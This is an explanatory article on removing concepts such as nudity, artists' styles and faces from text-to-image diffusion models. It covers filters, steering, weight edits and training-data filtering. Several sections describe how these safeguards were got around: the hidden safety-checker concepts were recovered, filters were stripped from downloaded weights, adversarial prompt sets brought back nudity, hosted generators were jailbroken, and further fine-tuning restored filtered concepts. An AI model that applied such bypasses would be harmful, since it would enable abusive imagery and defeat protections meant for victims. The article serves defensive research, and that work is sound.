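# Removing styles, identities and unsafe content from image generators

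## How text-to-image diffusion models turn words into images

Concept removal means stopping an image generator from producing some chosen thing, such as nudity, a particular artist's style or a real person's face. Developers attempt it by changing the training images, the way the model runs, or the model itself. Text-to-image models, which turn a written description (a prompt) into a picture, learn from enormous collections of captioned images gathered from the web, and they tend to learn to draw whatever is common in those collections. Robin Rombach and Patrick Esser, who developed Stable Diffusion, wrote in Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-4 Model Card* that the model's training collection, LAION-5B, contained adult material and that they considered the model unfit for use in products without additional safety mechanisms.

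Most of the early research on concept removal used Stable Diffusion 1.4 or a close relative, so it makes a good running example. Stability AI released version 1.4 to the public on 22 August 2022. It is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes predicted noise step by step until an image remains.

### One image, from prompt to pixels

Stable Diffusion uses a network called the text encoder to turn a prompt into numbers. Given "a photograph of an astronaut riding a horse", the example in Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion with Diffusers* (2022), the encoder splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of 768 numbers. The software pads every prompt to 77 tokens, so the result, called the text embedding, is always a table of 77 by 768 numbers. Stable Diffusion follows the design in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion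 Models* by Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021). They trained their text encoder together with the rest of the model, whereas Stable Diffusion uses an already trained, frozen encoder from CLIP, a model that OpenAI had trained to match pictures with captions.

Stable Diffusion starts with noise in a latent, a compressed form of an image that a separate network, the autoencoder, can expand into pixels. The latent for a 512 by 512 pixel picture has four channels of 64 by 64 numbers, or 16,384 in total, which is one forty-eighth of the 786,432 needed for the pixels. Rombach and colleagues introduced the compression because most of the bits in a digital image encode detail that people barely perceive, and diffusion on raw pixels uses computation on all of them. They estimated that training the strongest pixel-based models took 150 to 1,000 days on a single graphics processor. A number called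 the seed fixes the starting noise, so the same seed, prompt and settings give the same picture.

Next comes the U-Net, a convolutional network that squeezes the latent down to a coarse representation and then builds it back up, with shortcuts that carry fine detail across. It receives the noisy latent, the number of the current step and the text embedding, and it outputs an estimate of the noise in the latent. With 860 million parameters, against 123 million in the text encoder according to the developers' notes on Hugging Face, it makes up most of the model. (Newer generators such as Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX use an attention-only network, the diffusion transformer, in its place.)

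The training procedure is simple to state. The developers encode a captioned picture into a latent, add a known amount of random noise, and adjust the U-Net so as to shrink the squared difference between the noise they added and the noise it predicted:

loss = average of ‖ε − e(x, c)‖²

Here ε is the added noise, x the noisy latent, c the text embedding of the caption, and e(x, c) the U-Net's prediction; the step number is omitted for brevity. The network learns to draw astronauts, nudity or Van Gogh only because linking captions to what they refer to makes the noise easier to predict, since the objective has no term for any of these subjects.

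During generation, a fixed formula called the scheduler uses the U-Net's estimate to compute a slightly cleaner latent. The U-Net then makes a new estimate from that latent, and the process repeats, by default for 50 steps. When Hugging Face cut the number of steps to 15, the image of the astronaut and horse kept its composition, but the suit and the horse's shape were flawed. After the last step, the decoder half of the autoencoder expands the final latent into a 512 by 512 pixel image.

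### Cross-attention, where the prompt enters

The text embedding reaches the U-Net through its cross-attention layers, which sit at several depths of the network. Each of these layers has three learned matrices. W_Q turns the image features at every position of the picture into a query. W_K turns the vector of every token into a key, and W_V turns that same vector into a value. The layer compares each query with all the keys, converts the similarities into weights that add up to one, and gives each position a mixture of the values in those proportions:

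output = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V, with Q = W_Q f, K = W_K c, V = W_V c

In this formula, f is the image features, c is the text embedding, and d is the length of a key, included to keep the similarities from growing too large. Loosely, the key of the word "horse" determines where in the picture the word has an effect, and its value determines what the effect is.

The weights for each word can be laid out as a map. Hertz, Mokady and colleagues (2022), in *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control*, did this for Imagen, a Google model with the same kind of layer, and found that the pixels showing a bear had high weights for the word "bear". When they changed "lemon cake" to another kind of cake and kept only the seed, the composition changed completely. When they also reused the attention maps from the first run, the composition stayed and only the cake changed. Multiplying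 the weights of a single word made a ball more or less fluffy. Because they changed the maps rather than only observing them, this is fairly good evidence that cross-attention controls what each word contributes, at least in Imagen.

For Stable Diffusion, the evidence comes from work on adding new concepts. In *Multi-Concept Customization of Text-to-Image Diffusion*, Kumari, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained the whole U-Net further on pictures of a new object, such as a moongate (a circular garden gate), and measured how far each kind of layer moved from its starting values. Cross-attention layers changed much more than the others, although they hold only 5% of the parameters. Because the text features feed only into W_K and W_V, the researchers then trained just those two matrices in each cross-attention layer, plus a new word vector if the object had no name of its own. This needed as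 few as four pictures and about six minutes on two processors, and the results were on par with training every weight.

The prompt enters the model through cross-attention, but the ability to draw what it describes is spread more widely. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) compared two similar generated images of a car, one whose prompt contained the word "car" and one whose prompt did not. The contribution of cross-attention depended on the word, but the self-attention layers, in which positions of the image attend to each other, contributed features of a car in both cases. Much of the research on removal began from the idea that a concept can be removed through the same two small matrices by which it enters, and this result is a reason to be cautious about that idea.

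### Classifier-free guidance

A model that simply follows its own noise predictions tends to follow the prompt only loosely. The usual remedy is classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, developed. During training the developers drop the caption at random (for Stable Diffusion 1.4, in 10% of cases), so that one network learns to predict noise both with a prompt and without one. At each step of generation the software then runs the U-Net twice, once with the real prompt and once with an empty one, and amplifies the difference:

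guided = e(x) + s[e(x, c) − e(x)]

Here e(x) is the prediction without the prompt, e(x, c) is the prediction with it, and s is the guidance scale. In one dimension, suppose e(x) = 0.2 and e(x, c) = 0.8. With s = 1, the formula gives 0.8, the prediction with the prompt. With Hugging Face's default of s = 7.5, it gives 0.2 + 7.5 × 0.6 = 4.7, far above both predictions. The same calculation applies to each of the 16,384 numbers in a real latent. Ho and Salimans wrote the formula as (1 + w)e(x, c) − w·e(x), where w = s − 1. With w = 6.5, this gives 6.0 − 1.3 = 4.7, the same result.

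Exaggerating the difference between the two predictions helps because that difference points, roughly, from images in general towards images that fit the prompt, as if a classifier were judging the match. Ho and Salimans noted that for a real network no such classifier need exist. Pushing in that direction produces pictures that match the text better but vary less. Hugging Face recommended guidance scale values between 7 and 8.5 and cautioned that very large ones reduce diversity.

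A negative s moves the prediction away from the prompt. In the example, s = −1 gives 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4. Several methods for suppressing a concept rely on this change of sign.

### Changing a finished model, and who holds it

Training Stable Diffusion 1.4 took about 150,000 processor-hours, according to its developers, so people who want a model to do something new usually fine-tune an existing one, which means continuing its training on a small amount of new data or with a new objective. Fine-tuning can also change outputs it was not meant to affect. After Kumari and colleagues fine-tuned their model on moongates without any safeguard, a request for a photo of a moon produced something like a moongate. Adding 200 real images with related captions to the training data largely fixed this.

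Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a form of fine-tuning that takes less computation. It freezes a weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to W. For a 320 by 768 matrix, a LoRA of rank 4 trains 4,352 entries instead of 245,760. The resulting file is small, and users share such files separately from the model, each one adding a character, a person or a style. LoRA can also be used for removal. MACE, a method from 2024, trains one LoRA for each concept to be erased and then merges them into the model. According to *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026), it can erase up to 100 concepts at once.

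Textual inversion takes a few example images and searches for a new word vector that makes the model depict what they show. The user can then put the invented word into any prompt. Because the model's weights don't change, the model must already have been able to generate anything the word produces. This makes textual inversion a demanding test of claims that a concept has been removed.

Who can do any of this depends on how the developer distributes the model. A hosted model stays on the company's servers, and users send prompts and get pictures back. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the parameters, run them and modify them. Stability AI offered Stable Diffusion both ways, through a website called DreamStudio and as files for anyone with a sufficiently powerful graphics card. In *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*, Willison (2022) considered the downloadable files the crucial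 difference from OpenAI's DALL·E. A company that runs a safety filter on its own servers applies it to every user, but on a private computer the owner can remove it. Stability AI explained in *Stable Diffusion Public Release* that its safety classifier was on by default and that users could readily adjust its parameters. In CompVis' *stable-diffusion-v1-4* repository, the safety checker has its own folder, next to those of the text encoder, the U-Net and the autoencoder.

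Researchers evaluate removal mostly with four automatic measures, all imperfect substitutes for a human viewer. FID (Fréchet Inception Distance) measures how closely a set of generated images resembles a set of real ones, and lower values mean a closer match. The CLIP score measures how well an image fits its prompt by comparing the numerical representations CLIP produces for each. A nudity detector is an image classifier that flags exposed body parts, so researchers can count how many of a model's images contain them. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the erased or blocked concept still appears.

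### Four things called removal

One way to build an image generator that doesn't produce nudity is to remove nude images from the training set, so the model never learns to depict it. A developer who discovers a problem after training has to pay to train the model again.

Blocking does not change the model. Separate software inspects the prompt or the finished picture and withholds the result. For example, when the safety checker in Stable Diffusion 1.4 flags a picture the model has generated, the user gets a black image instead.

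Steering happens inside the denoising loop. At each step, the software makes an extra prediction for the unwanted concept, then applies the guidance formula with its sign reversed to push the latent away from that concept. The model's weights don't change, so anyone who runs the loop on their own machine can leave the steering out.

The remaining option is to change the trained model's weights so that it no longer generates the concept but keeps its other abilities. A developer can do this by fine-tuning the U-Net or the text encoder. The key and value matrices can also be edited without training because they are linear maps of the text embedding. *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (2023) shows how to compute new ones by solving an equation. Gandikota and colleagues argued that changing the weights, unlike adding a filter or a steering term, would hold up even against a user who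 has the weights. If so, it would be the obvious choice for open-weight models, and much of the later research tests whether such changes do hold up.

The literature does not always distinguish consistently between erasure, steering and filtering. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim and Qi, 2025) counts steering and some prompt filters as concept erasure, provided they act while the model runs. Gandikota and colleagues had earlier grouped steering with output filters, because a user with access to the parameters can get around both. Using "erasure" only for changes to the weights is more useful when considering which protections remain after someone downloads the model.

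Developers and researchers tried all four approaches on Stable Diffusion in quick succession. The model came out in August 2022 with an output filter. That November, Safe Latent Diffusion introduced a steering method, and Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2.0, which it had trained on filtered images. OpenAI had already filtered DALL·E 2's training images in spring 2022. Methods that change the model's weights followed from March 2023.

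## Blocking unsafe images at generation time, from 2022

### The safety checker in Stable Diffusion

The safety checker that came with Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses CLIP's image encoder to turn each finished picture into a vector of 768 numbers, then compares it with 17 fixed vectors, each the CLIP embedding of a word or short phrase. Because CLIP matches pictures with captions, a picture of a naked person should land close to the vector for "nude". The checker measures closeness by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Each of the 17 vectors has its own threshold, between 0.18 and 0.22, and the checker blacks out any picture whose similarity to a vector exceeds that vector's threshold. If a picture is close to any of three further vectors, called "special care" concepts in the code, the checker lowers all 17 thresholds by 0.01.

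The developers published the code and the vectors but not the words the vectors encoded. Within two months of the release, Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, searched for the words by running long lists of candidates through the same CLIP model and comparing the resulting vectors with the published ones. They identified 15 of the 17 words exactly and came close on the other two. An obscure list kept by LAION, the group that compiled the training data, later confirmed their result.

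All 17 concern nudity or sex, and the three special care vectors stand for depictions of children. None covers violence or gore, and violent pictures passed the checker in the researchers' tests, as did some sexual ones. The checker also blocked harmless pictures, including 8 of the 15 that Rando and colleagues got when they requested a photograph of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit. It blocked none when they replaced Trump with Joe Biden, Penelope Cruz, "a man" or "a woman". CLIP places pictures of Trump near the vector for "nsfw", so the similarity threshold clearly picked up an association that nobody chose, though the test was small.

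The developers said they had hidden the words to avoid showing users explicit text. Rando and colleagues replied that people building applications couldn't compensate for gaps they didn't know about.

Documentation would not have stopped anyone with a downloaded copy from deleting the checker. In *Safe Latent Diffusion*, Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022) tested the image generator on Lexica, a website for searching and making Stable Diffusion pictures, using examples they knew the checker would withhold. Lexica produced the pictures, apparently without any restriction.

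### Negative prompts

Simply asking the model to leave something out of a picture works badly. According to Koulischer, Deleu and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models*, a request to Stable Diffusion for a gentleman "without a mustache" almost always yields a man with one. Many interfaces therefore offer a second text box for a negative prompt, where the user would type "a mustache". The software then uses the prediction for the negative prompt where classifier-free guidance would use the prediction for the empty prompt:

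guided = e(x, n) + s[e(x, c) − e(x, n)]

Here n is the embedding of the negative prompt. Guidance now amplifies the difference between what the user wants and doesn't want, and the U-Net still runs only twice per step.

The formula can distort pictures that never contained the unwanted thing. In the one-dimensional example from the previous section, e(x) = 0.2, e(x, c) = 0.8 and s = 7.5 gave 4.7. Suppose the prompt asks for a bowl of fruit, the negative prompt is "nudity", and e(x, n) = 0. There is no nudity to remove, but the result becomes 0 + 7.5 × 0.8 = 6.0. In general, the substitution shifts the result by −(s − 1)[e(x, n) − e(x)], so here a gap of 0.2 between the two baselines produces a shift of 1.3. The size of the shift does not depend on whether the picture was heading towards nudity.

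The formula also fails in the opposite case. If the prompt and the negative prompt give the same prediction, say 0.8, the difference is zero and the result is 0.8, which is the model's prediction for the unwanted concept. Jain, Shibuya and colleagues (2024) call this guidance collapse in *Rethinking Negative Prompting for Concept Suppression*. The repulsion is weakest for the prompts closest to what the negative prompt is meant to suppress.

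### Safe Latent Diffusion

Schramowski and colleagues proposed a steering method that leaves the negative prompt free for the user and intervenes more selectively. At each step, it makes one prediction for the empty prompt, one for the user's prompt, and one for a fixed text u that lists 20 unsafe terms, such as "hate", "violence", "nudity" and "weapons".

guided = e(x) + s[e(x, c) − e(x) − μ(e(x, u) − e(x))]

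The safety direction is e(x, u) − e(x), which points from images in general towards unsafe ones. The factor μ, calculated separately for each number in the latent, controls how much of that direction the software subtracts. Where the user's prediction exceeds the unsafe one by at least a threshold λ, μ is zero. Elsewhere it is the size of the difference between them multiplied by a safety scale, up to a maximum of 1. (The printed equation has "max" where the text describes a cap, but only a cap fits the large scales that the researchers recommend.)

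In the fruit example, with e(x, u) = 0 and the method's medium setting of λ = 0.01, the difference is 0.8, so the steering stays off and the result remains 4.7. If e(x, u) is 0.9 instead, the difference is −0.1, the medium scale of 1,000 raises μ to its cap, and the result is 0.2 + 7.5 × (0.6 − 0.7) = −0.55. Guidance now pushes away from the prompt instead of towards it. The rule is crude because it compares single numbers, and one can fall below the other in a harmless picture too.

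Two further controls limit the damage. During a warm-up period the steering does nothing, so the overall composition can form first. Momentum then strengthens the correction wherever it keeps pointing the same way. Schramowski and colleagues offered four settings:

| Setting | Warm-up steps | Safety scale | Threshold λ | Images flagged on I2P | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | – | – | – | 39% | 14.43 |
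| Weak | 15 | 200 | 0 | 29% | 15.81 |
| Medium | 10 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 19% | 16.90 |
| Strong | 7 | 2,000 | 0.025 | 13% | 18.28 |
| Max | 0 | 5,000 | 1.0 | 9% | 18.76 |

The weak setting usually removes superficial blood splatters but may leave nudity in an oil painting. On explicit prompts, the medium setting tended to add something like a bikini, and the two strongest settings added something more like a dress.

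The percentages come from I2P (Inappropriate Image Prompts), a benchmark built by the same researchers. They searched Lexica with 26 keywords covering hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity, and took the prompts behind the top 250 images for each. Removing duplicates left 4,703 prompts. Perspective, an automatic scorer of offensive text, rated only 1.5% of these as toxic. The researchers generated ten images per prompt and counted an image as inappropriate if either of two classifiers flagged it. They used NudeNet to detect exposed genitalia and Q16 to detect a wider range of content.

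Unmodified Stable Diffusion produced flagged images 39% of the time, although the prompts were mostly innocuous in wording. A separate test used prompts made of a nationality followed by "body". Over 75% of the images for Japan were nude, against an average of 35% across 50 countries. The strong setting reduced nudity to 12% for Japan and about 9% on average.

The reduction on I2P is large, and the true figure at the max setting may be lower than 9%, because Q16 also flags harmless pictures at roughly that rate. The comparison with negative prompting is less favourable than the researchers suggested. Using the same list of terms as an ordinary negative prompt gave 18%, about as good as the medium setting, and only the two strongest settings beat it. The user study doesn't establish the slight preference for steered images that the researchers reported, because their figure of roughly 60%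 includes everyone who judged the two versions equal. FID also got worse with every increase in strength.

Jain and colleagues later tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 on harder prompts, using Ring-A-Bell's three adversarial sets, which were built to bring back nudity. The max setting let nudity through in 23% to 42% of cases, compared with 18% to 35% for a plain negative prompt. The negative prompt listed only words for nudity, which probably helped. On violence, the max setting did better, failing 40.4% of the time while the negative prompt failed 94.8% of the time.

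Safe Latent Diffusion works only if the model has learned what unsafe images look like, because the safety direction is one of the model's own predictions. Schramowski and colleagues therefore advised against removing all such material from the training data, whereas Rando and colleagues thought careful curation would probably do far more than any output filter. When Schramowski and colleagues applied their method to Stable Diffusion 2.0, whose training images had been filtered, the combination reduced unsafe output more than either measure alone. From 2023, researchers also used sign-reversed guidance as a training signal, to build the suppression into the weights.

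### Steering only when and where it is needed

Koulischer and colleagues traced the distortion to the constant strength of negative guidance. Reversing the sign of ordinary guidance creates a push that grows with distance from the unwanted concept, so it is strongest when it is least needed. Their dynamic version multiplies the strength by p/(1 − p), where p is the estimated probability that the picture shows the unwanted concept. At p = 0.01 the factor is about 0.01, and at p = 0.9 it is 9. The software updates p during denoising by tracking how well each step fits the unwanted concept. In a one-dimensional test where p was known exactly, this reproduced the correct distribution while negative prompting failed completely, although the researchers cautioned that the failure need not be as severe in high dimensions. Dynamic guidance also did better at removing single classes from models trained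 on small images of digits and everyday objects. With Stable Diffusion, it switched off when the negative prompt was unrelated to the picture.

Jain and colleagues addressed guidance collapse instead. Their method starts from the unconditional prediction and subtracts the negative one only inside the brackets:

guided = e(x) + s[e(x, c) − e(x, n)]

When both predictions are 0.8, the result is now the neutral prediction, 0.2, instead of 0.8. For the bowl of fruit, however, the formula gives 0.2 + 7.5 × 0.8 = 6.2, even further from 4.7 than before. This unconditional anchoring fixes the fallback but not the distortion. Safe Latent Diffusion computes the same thing, apart from momentum, when μ is 1 everywhere.

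Their method also makes a small correction to the latent when the two predictions are already close. This pulls them closer together, so a suspicious prompt loses its influence and the model falls back on the neutral prediction. With both parts, nudity appeared in 1% to 2% of attempts on the Ring-A-Bell sets. On the newer FLUX.1-dev, the rate on one of those sets fell from 82% to 7%. The side effects were small for ordinary captions, but when the method suppressed one object out of ten, a classifier's accuracy on images of the other nine dropped from 78.2% to 55.8%.

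Using a single description for all unsafe content also causes problems. In *Keep It CALM*, Park, Lee and Shim (2026) collected 30 phrases for each of I2P's seven categories and compared their text embeddings. The categories had no more in common with each other than unrelated harmless topics did, so a narrow "unsafe" region missed many harms, and widening it damaged nearby harmless ideas. A simple classifier trained to separate unsafe phrases from harmless ones wrongly flagged 27% of harmless phrases about subjects such as medical emergencies, combat sports and historical conflicts, against 3.4% of other harmless phrases. These findings apply most directly to methods that edit the prompt's representation, but a list of 20 assorted terms treats unsafe content as a single concept in much the same way.

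*Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Kil, Nam and colleagues, 2026) divides each unsafe concept into families, such as "naked body" and "sexual acts", and pairs each family with a safe counterpart, such as "clothed person". The method starts steering only when the direction of the user's prompt is close enough to the unsafe one. It then locates the affected regions with cross-attention maps, computed from the family's keywords and example images, and steers only those regions away from the unsafe family and towards its safe counterpart. For the fruit picture, the result should stay at 4.7 because the steering never starts. When the researchers removed this condition and steered at every step, images matched their prompts less well, and the average rate of safe images on I2P fell from 73.6% to 63.8%.

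They judged safety with a vision-language model, which can answer questions about a picture, because older detectors often accept meaningless noise as safe. On one set of Ring-A-Bell prompts, 96.2% of images passed, compared with 57.0% for Safe Latent Diffusion's max setting. Images rated partly unsafe also counted as passing, so these rates overstate how many images were fully safe. Even so, on I2P prompts chosen for their high toxicity, only 46.7% passed in the illegal activity category. On Stable Diffusion 3, the average I2P score rose from 41.2% to 65.0%. Park and colleagues, whose method steers towards matched harmless phrases, still found nudity in 43% of attempts on FLUX.1 and described their method as one layer of protection.

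### Layers in hosted generators

The operator of a hosted generator can check the prompt before generation, train the model to avoid certain content, and check the finished image before showing it. OpenAI's DALL·E already had a prompt filter in 2022. The I2P results suggest that a prompt check isn't enough, because most of those prompts contained nothing offensive and many still led to unsafe pictures.

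In 2026 the security company Mindgard found a similar weakness in ChatGPT. A slightly altered version of a popular joke prompt produced gory and sexualised images, although it specified no subject, according to MyJoyOnline's *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find*, which draws on BBC reporting. OpenAI said it had multiple layers of protection and had added safeguards against this type of prompt, but Mindgard reported that further small changes still produced disturbing images. According to Watson's *Forscher knacken Nacktbild-Sperren von OpenAI und Google*, ChatGPT Images 2.5 and Google's Nano Banana 2.1 were markedly easier to get past than their predecessors in automated tests by the security company White Circle in autumn 2026.

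## Filtering the training images, from 2022

Unlike output checks and steering, a training filter removes unwanted images before the model trains on them. Training collections hold hundreds of millions or billions of images, too many to inspect by hand. Developers therefore label a small sample, train a classifier on it, and use the classifier to score the rest. They then drop every image whose score exceeds a threshold, along with its caption.

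A filter with a strict threshold removes most of the unwanted images but also discards many harmless ones, while a lenient threshold keeps more of both.

### GLIDE and DALL·E 2

OpenAI started with its broadest filter, which was meant to remove every training image that contained a person. In *GLIDE*, Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues (2021) described a text-to-image model that came before DALL·E 2. They used the filter for a smaller version because they worried that releasing the full model would make convincing fake photographs easy to produce. To build the filter, they labelled several thousand images, turned each into a vector with CLIP's image encoder, and trained a simple classifier on the vectors. They set the threshold so that the classifier would miss fewer than 1% of pictures of people, and they found no misses when they checked 1,024 further images.

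They also filtered out violent images and two hate symbols common in the United States, but expected that hate symbols from elsewhere had stayed in. They tried to make the filtered model produce people but never got a recognisable human. The model also drew an orange triangle and a recycling symbol less faithfully than a model of the same size trained on all the data, although no filter had targeted either. The researchers suspected that the smaller dataset was the cause.

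They then used a public CLIP model, trained on unfiltered data, to guide the filtered model towards a prompt. The combination produced some face-like images. The same CLIP model often did better with another public generator, so the filtered model added little risk. But the test showed that someone who has a model's weights can use other sources to supply knowledge it lacks.

A general-purpose product has to be able to draw people, so OpenAI removed only graphic violence and sexual content from DALL·E 2's training images. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes how its staff improved the filtering classifiers in rounds. To reduce false alarms, they labelled images that the current version had flagged. To find what it missed, they searched for images resembling known examples that it tended to misclassify. They chose a strict threshold and lost about 5% of the dataset, most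 of it harmless. They reasoned that a developer can always teach a model something later, but making it forget is much harder.

To test the filters, OpenAI trained two GLIDE models with identical settings, one on the original data and one on the filtered data. The filtered model generally produced less explicit and less graphic content. For the prompt "a ceo", it produced almost only images of men, while the unfiltered model favoured men less strongly. The likely reason was that filtering had reduced the frequency of the word "woman" in the captions by 14% and of "man" by only 6%. OpenAI suspected that the original data showed women in sexualised contexts more often than men, and that the classifiers themselves might be biased.

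OpenAI corrected the imbalance by giving some of the remaining images more weight in training. If a collection is half cats and half dogs, and a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs, counting each remaining dog twice restores the balance. OpenAI automated this with another classifier, which estimated the probability that an image came from the original collection rather than the filtered one. An image with an 80% probability received a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4. OpenAI deliberately kept this classifier weak so that it would pick up broad categories instead of relearning the filter's rule. After reweighting, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" in captions were both within 1% of their original values. OpenAI acknowledged that caption words are only a rough measure of bias. Reweighting also cannot restore the variety lost with the removed images.

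### Stable Diffusion 2.0

Stability AI filtered a much larger, public source, LAION-5B, which lists more than 5.8 billion pairs of images and texts from Common Crawl, an archive of the web (Schuhmann et al., 2022). According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion 2.0 Release*, the developers started from a subset chosen for its visual appeal and removed adult content with LAION's detector, which scores each image from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be unsafe. A model card for the version 2 line, Hugging Face's *coreml-stable-diffusion-2-1-base*, gives the threshold as 0.1 and calls it conservative. An image could therefore be removed even if its score meant it was probably safe.

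Version 2.0 could still make explicit images, although Artnet News reported in 2022 that the filter had removed that ability. Gandikota and colleagues ran the 4,703 I2P prompts through versions 1.4 and 2.0 and counted the images in which a nudity detector found exposed body parts. Version 1.4 produced 796 and version 2.0 produced 417, a drop of 48%. The drop can't be credited entirely to the filter, because version 2.0 also had a new text encoder and new training data. Gandikota and colleagues noted that retraining costs too much for anyone to trace a particular ability to a particular change in the data.

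Complaints came quickly. Users on Reddit and Discord accused the company of betraying open-source values, and one of them, whom Artnet News quoted, asked "What happened to being a snapshot of the internet?" Others said that the quality of the pictures had suffered. (Many artists' names also stopped working as prompts, which Willison (2022), in *29th November 2022*, put down to the new text encoder.)

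Stability AI conceded part of the criticism within weeks. It wrote in *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) that version 2.0 had improved images of architecture, wildlife and landscapes, but that the filter had "dramatically cut down on the number of people" in the dataset. It made version 2.1 by training version 2.0 further on less strictly filtered data. A summary by the software vendor PromptLayer, *stable-diffusion-2-1-base*, gives the new threshold as 0.98, which would remove only images that the detector scored as almost certainly unsafe.

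OpenAI also started with strict filters and loosened them after seeing what else they removed. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* explains that this change enlarged the training set and reduced the model's bias against generating women. The company relied on further safeguards around the model, such as refusals by ChatGPT.

### Illegal images in LAION-5B

In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research centre that studied the abuse of online services, reported that LAION-5B contained links to child sexual abuse material. It identified 3,226 suspected entries, roughly one in 1.8 million, and outside organisations confirmed about a thousand of them. Even so, anyone who had downloaded the images behind the links probably possessed illegal pictures without knowing it. LAION had tried to prevent this by removing material before it published the dataset, using keyword searches and hashes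 (digital fingerprints of known abuse images), according to *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025).

LAION took the dataset offline. In August 2024 it published a cleaned edition, Re-LAION-5B, after checking the dataset's links against lists from child protection organisations and removing 2,236 links. This did not change models already trained on the old edition.

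The Stanford researchers did not think that these images alone explained why models could produce abusive pictures. Image generators can combine things they have learned separately. For example, a model can draw an astronaut on a horse without training on a picture of one, provided that its training data includes astronauts and people on horses. A model that has learned what children look like and what adult sexual content looks like may likewise be able to combine the two, even if its training data held no illegal images. For this reason, the child safety organisations Thorn and All Tech Is Human recommended that developers keep images of children out of any dataset that includes adult sexual content. OpenAI, Meta and Google were among the companies that pledged to follow their recommendations.

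### Testing a filter that removes children

Creţu and colleagues pointed out that nobody had checked whether removing children would work. Their study, which the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy accepted for 2026, begins by defining what success would mean. They borrowed the idea of a security game from cryptography, in which an attacker plays against the developer and the attacker's chance of winning measures how weak the defence is. A round has four steps:

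1. The attacker may modify the model. With a hosted model this step usually changes nothing.
2. The attacker draws a prompt and some starting noise.
3. The model generates an image.
4. A judge decides whether the image shows what the attacker wanted. If it does, the attacker wins.

Let r be the chance of winning with a single image. The chance of at least one win in n independent tries is

1 − (1 − r)^n

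If r = 0.25, ten tries give 1 − 0.75^10 = 94.4% and eleven give 95.8%, so the attacker needs eleven tries for at least a 95% chance of winning. Creţu and colleagues call this number of tries Q. The total effort is the time it takes to modify the model plus Q times the time it takes to make and check one image. A defence works if this total is more time than an attacker would be willing to spend.

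The formula sets a demanding standard. Even if only one image in 10,000 succeeded, about 30,000 tries would be enough, and at ten seconds each they would take three and a half days. Creţu and colleagues doubted that a wait of days would deter people who already break the law to get such material.

#### How many images the detectors missed

The researchers tested more than 20 ways of finding children in captioned images. Some estimated ages from faces, some searched captions for words from lists of up to 556 entries, and others used a language model or a model that can answer questions about pictures. They tested these methods on about 10,000 images from CC3M, a carefully captioned collection, and 2,000 from LAION-Face, a set of LAION images with faces. They counted drawings and partial views of a child's body as well as photographs.

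The best detector caught 93.9% of the images of children in CC3M. It combined a question-answering model with the longest word list, and it also flagged 35% of the images without children, partly because it matched fragments of words ("brat" occurs in "celebration"). On LAION-Face the best combination caught 92.4%, but running it over the full collection would have cost an estimated $23,400 and taken more than 30 years with one image processed at a time. The researchers used the CC3M detector on both collections, although it caught only 87.3% on LAION-Face. They estimated that about 9,800 images of children remained in CC3M and 519,000 in LAION-Face. A detector that caught 93.9% would miss more than four million images of children in a collection of a billion images, 7% of which showed children.

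#### What the filtered models could still produce

Creţu and colleagues trained models with Stable Diffusion 1's architecture from scratch, with and without the filter but otherwise identically. They could not legally or ethically test for abuse material, so they tested a harmless substitute, "child wearing glasses". Like the harmful case, it combines the filtered concept with another concept that stays in the data, and glasses can make it harder to judge whether a person is a child. They recruited 1,135 raters, who saw only these harmless pictures and scored on a seven-point scale how confident they were that an image showed a child wearing glasses. An image counted as a win if a rater was at least slightly confident.

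| Test of the filtered model | Training set | Fall in raters' confidence, against the unfiltered model | Tries needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts written by the researchers | CC3M | 2.38 points | 12 |
| | LAION-Face | 2.06 points | 9 |
| Prompts found by automated search | CC3M | 1.88 points | 9 |
| | LAION-Face | 1.75 points | 7 |
| Further training on images of children | CC3M | 0.90 points | one more than unfiltered |
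| | LAION-Face | 0.42 points | same as unfiltered |

With the filter, raters were much less confident, and they judged the average age in the CC3M model's successful images to be 15.0, compared with 7.6 without it. But an attacker who can only send prompts still needs at most a dozen tries.

For open models, the protection nearly disappeared after further training, although the people in the images still looked a few years older than those in the unfiltered model's images. A smaller panel of five internal raters found that adapting the models to a particular person worked as well on filtered models as on unfiltered ones.

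A better detector would not solve the problem for open models. To imitate a perfect filter, the researchers tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 on Sprigatito, a Pokémon that first appeared after the model was trained. No prompt they tried produced it. After further training on pictures of Sprigatito, the model drew it wearing glasses in 87 of 100 images. The name contains the Spanish word for kitten, which might have helped, so they repeated the test with the letters of the name shuffled and got 85.

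#### Damage to neighbouring concepts

Filtering barely changed standard quality scores, but these averages can hide problems with specific prompts. The filtered LAION-Face model had trouble with "playground", probably because most playground pictures with a visible face show a child. The filtered CC3M model, whose training data include many pictures without people, had no significant difficulty. For "mother", raters judged the women in the filtered models' images to be about 9 to 12 years older than those in the unfiltered models' images, and the filtered LAION-Face model's images more often resembled paintings than photographs. A detector with fewer false alarms fixed some of these problems but made the CC3M model worse at playgrounds.

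### How strong the case for filtering is

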